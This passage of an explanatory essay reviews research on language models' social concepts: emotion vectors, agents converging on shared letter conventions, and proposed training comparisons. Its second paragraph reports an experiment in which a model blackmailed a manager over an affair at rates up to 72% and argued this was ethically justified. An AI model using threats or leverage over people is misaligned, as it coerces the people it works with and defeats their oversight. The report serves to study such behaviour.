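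The emotion vectors probably come mostly from human text rather than later training as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with the version trained only to predict text, and found broadly similar patterns of emotion. Later training mainly increased the activity of gloomy and reflective emotions and reduced that of exuberant or spiteful ones. The two versions also ranked activities similarly, except that the finished model ranked harmful ones lower.

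The blackmail experiment shows that a model can understand a norm without following it. To blackmail the manager, the model has to understand that he wants to keep the affair secret and that a threat might influence him. It had the same information in every condition, but its blackmail rate ranged from 0% to 72%. When the researchers subtracted the "nervous" vector, the model blackmailed him more often and argued that this was ethically justified, so fluent moral reasoning is weak evidence that a model will behave well.

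### Conventions among language models

If each model brings social concepts from its training, a group of models starts with those concepts too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of models could settle on a shared convention in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). In the main experiment, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs. Each copy chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. The prompt explained these rules and listed the copy's last five rounds, but did not mention the larger group.

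With each of the four models tested, groups came to agree on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds. Nobody had told them to agree as a group, so the agreement came from their interactions. But it doesn't depend on anything learned from human text, since agreement grew in much the same way in a simple mathematical model whose agents just remember and reuse names. The language models did need their training to follow the written instructions, whereas the simple agents have their rules built in.

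The choice of letter depended more on the language models. When all 26 letters were available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents already strongly preferred it. In another experiment, agents could choose only Q or M. New agents were almost evenly split, but groups settled on one letter more often than the other, which Ashery and colleagues call a collective bias.

In one model, this bias came from how agents responded to failure. After failing with M and then Q, an agent chose M next 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry was already in how each agent responded to its memory, so the group did not have to create it. It could not affect an agent's first choice, so it did not appear in tests of agents without any memory.

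Once a group had agreed on a convention, researchers could sometimes overturn it by adding agents that always chose the other letter. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

These conventions are simpler than the social concepts on the higher rungs. Agents respond to what their partners did, which is rung 1, but the prompt doesn't tell them who their partners are, so they can't keep a record of each one. They also can't punish a partner for choosing another letter, and nothing in the experiment shows that they regard that choice as wrong.

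### The missing comparison

To find out how much of a model's social understanding comes from human text about people, researchers could compare it with three networks of the same design. One would be untrained, one would be trained on data unrelated to social life, and one would be trained on ordinary text with the social content removed.

Only the first comparison has been made, and only in part. Little can be concluded from labels on the features of the random transformers described earlier, and training on a modest amount of human text was not enough for the undertrained Pythia models to pass one false-belief test. But an untrained language model would fail such a test anyway, because it can't yet produce sensible words. A fairer comparison would measure how many social examples each network needs before it passes.

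Researchers have proposed versions of the third comparison. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) suggests training models on text with and without words such as "know" and "believe", then testing how well they reason about mental states. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* calls for training models on text that excludes the usual false-belief stories. Nobody seems to have published the results of either experiment, or of training a model on entirely non-social data and then testing it for social concepts.

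The results would need careful interpretation. A model trained on text without the words "know" and "believe" might still predict that Anji opens the drawer, but it could have learned this from stories in which people look for things in the wrong place. If it failed a question about what Anji "thinks", it might have the concept and lack only the word. Removing all social content would be much harder than deleting a few verbs, because people write nearly all text for other people to read.

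Training on non-social data would make a cleaner test. Researchers could train one network on weather records or protein sequences, leave an identical one untrained, and then teach both from the same small set of stories about people. If the first network learned to track false beliefs from far fewer stories, it would have learned something useful for social concepts from data without any people in it. If both needed the same number, that would suggest the concept came from the stories. Computer code would be a poor choice of training data because programmers fill it with owners, permissions and comments addressed to one another.
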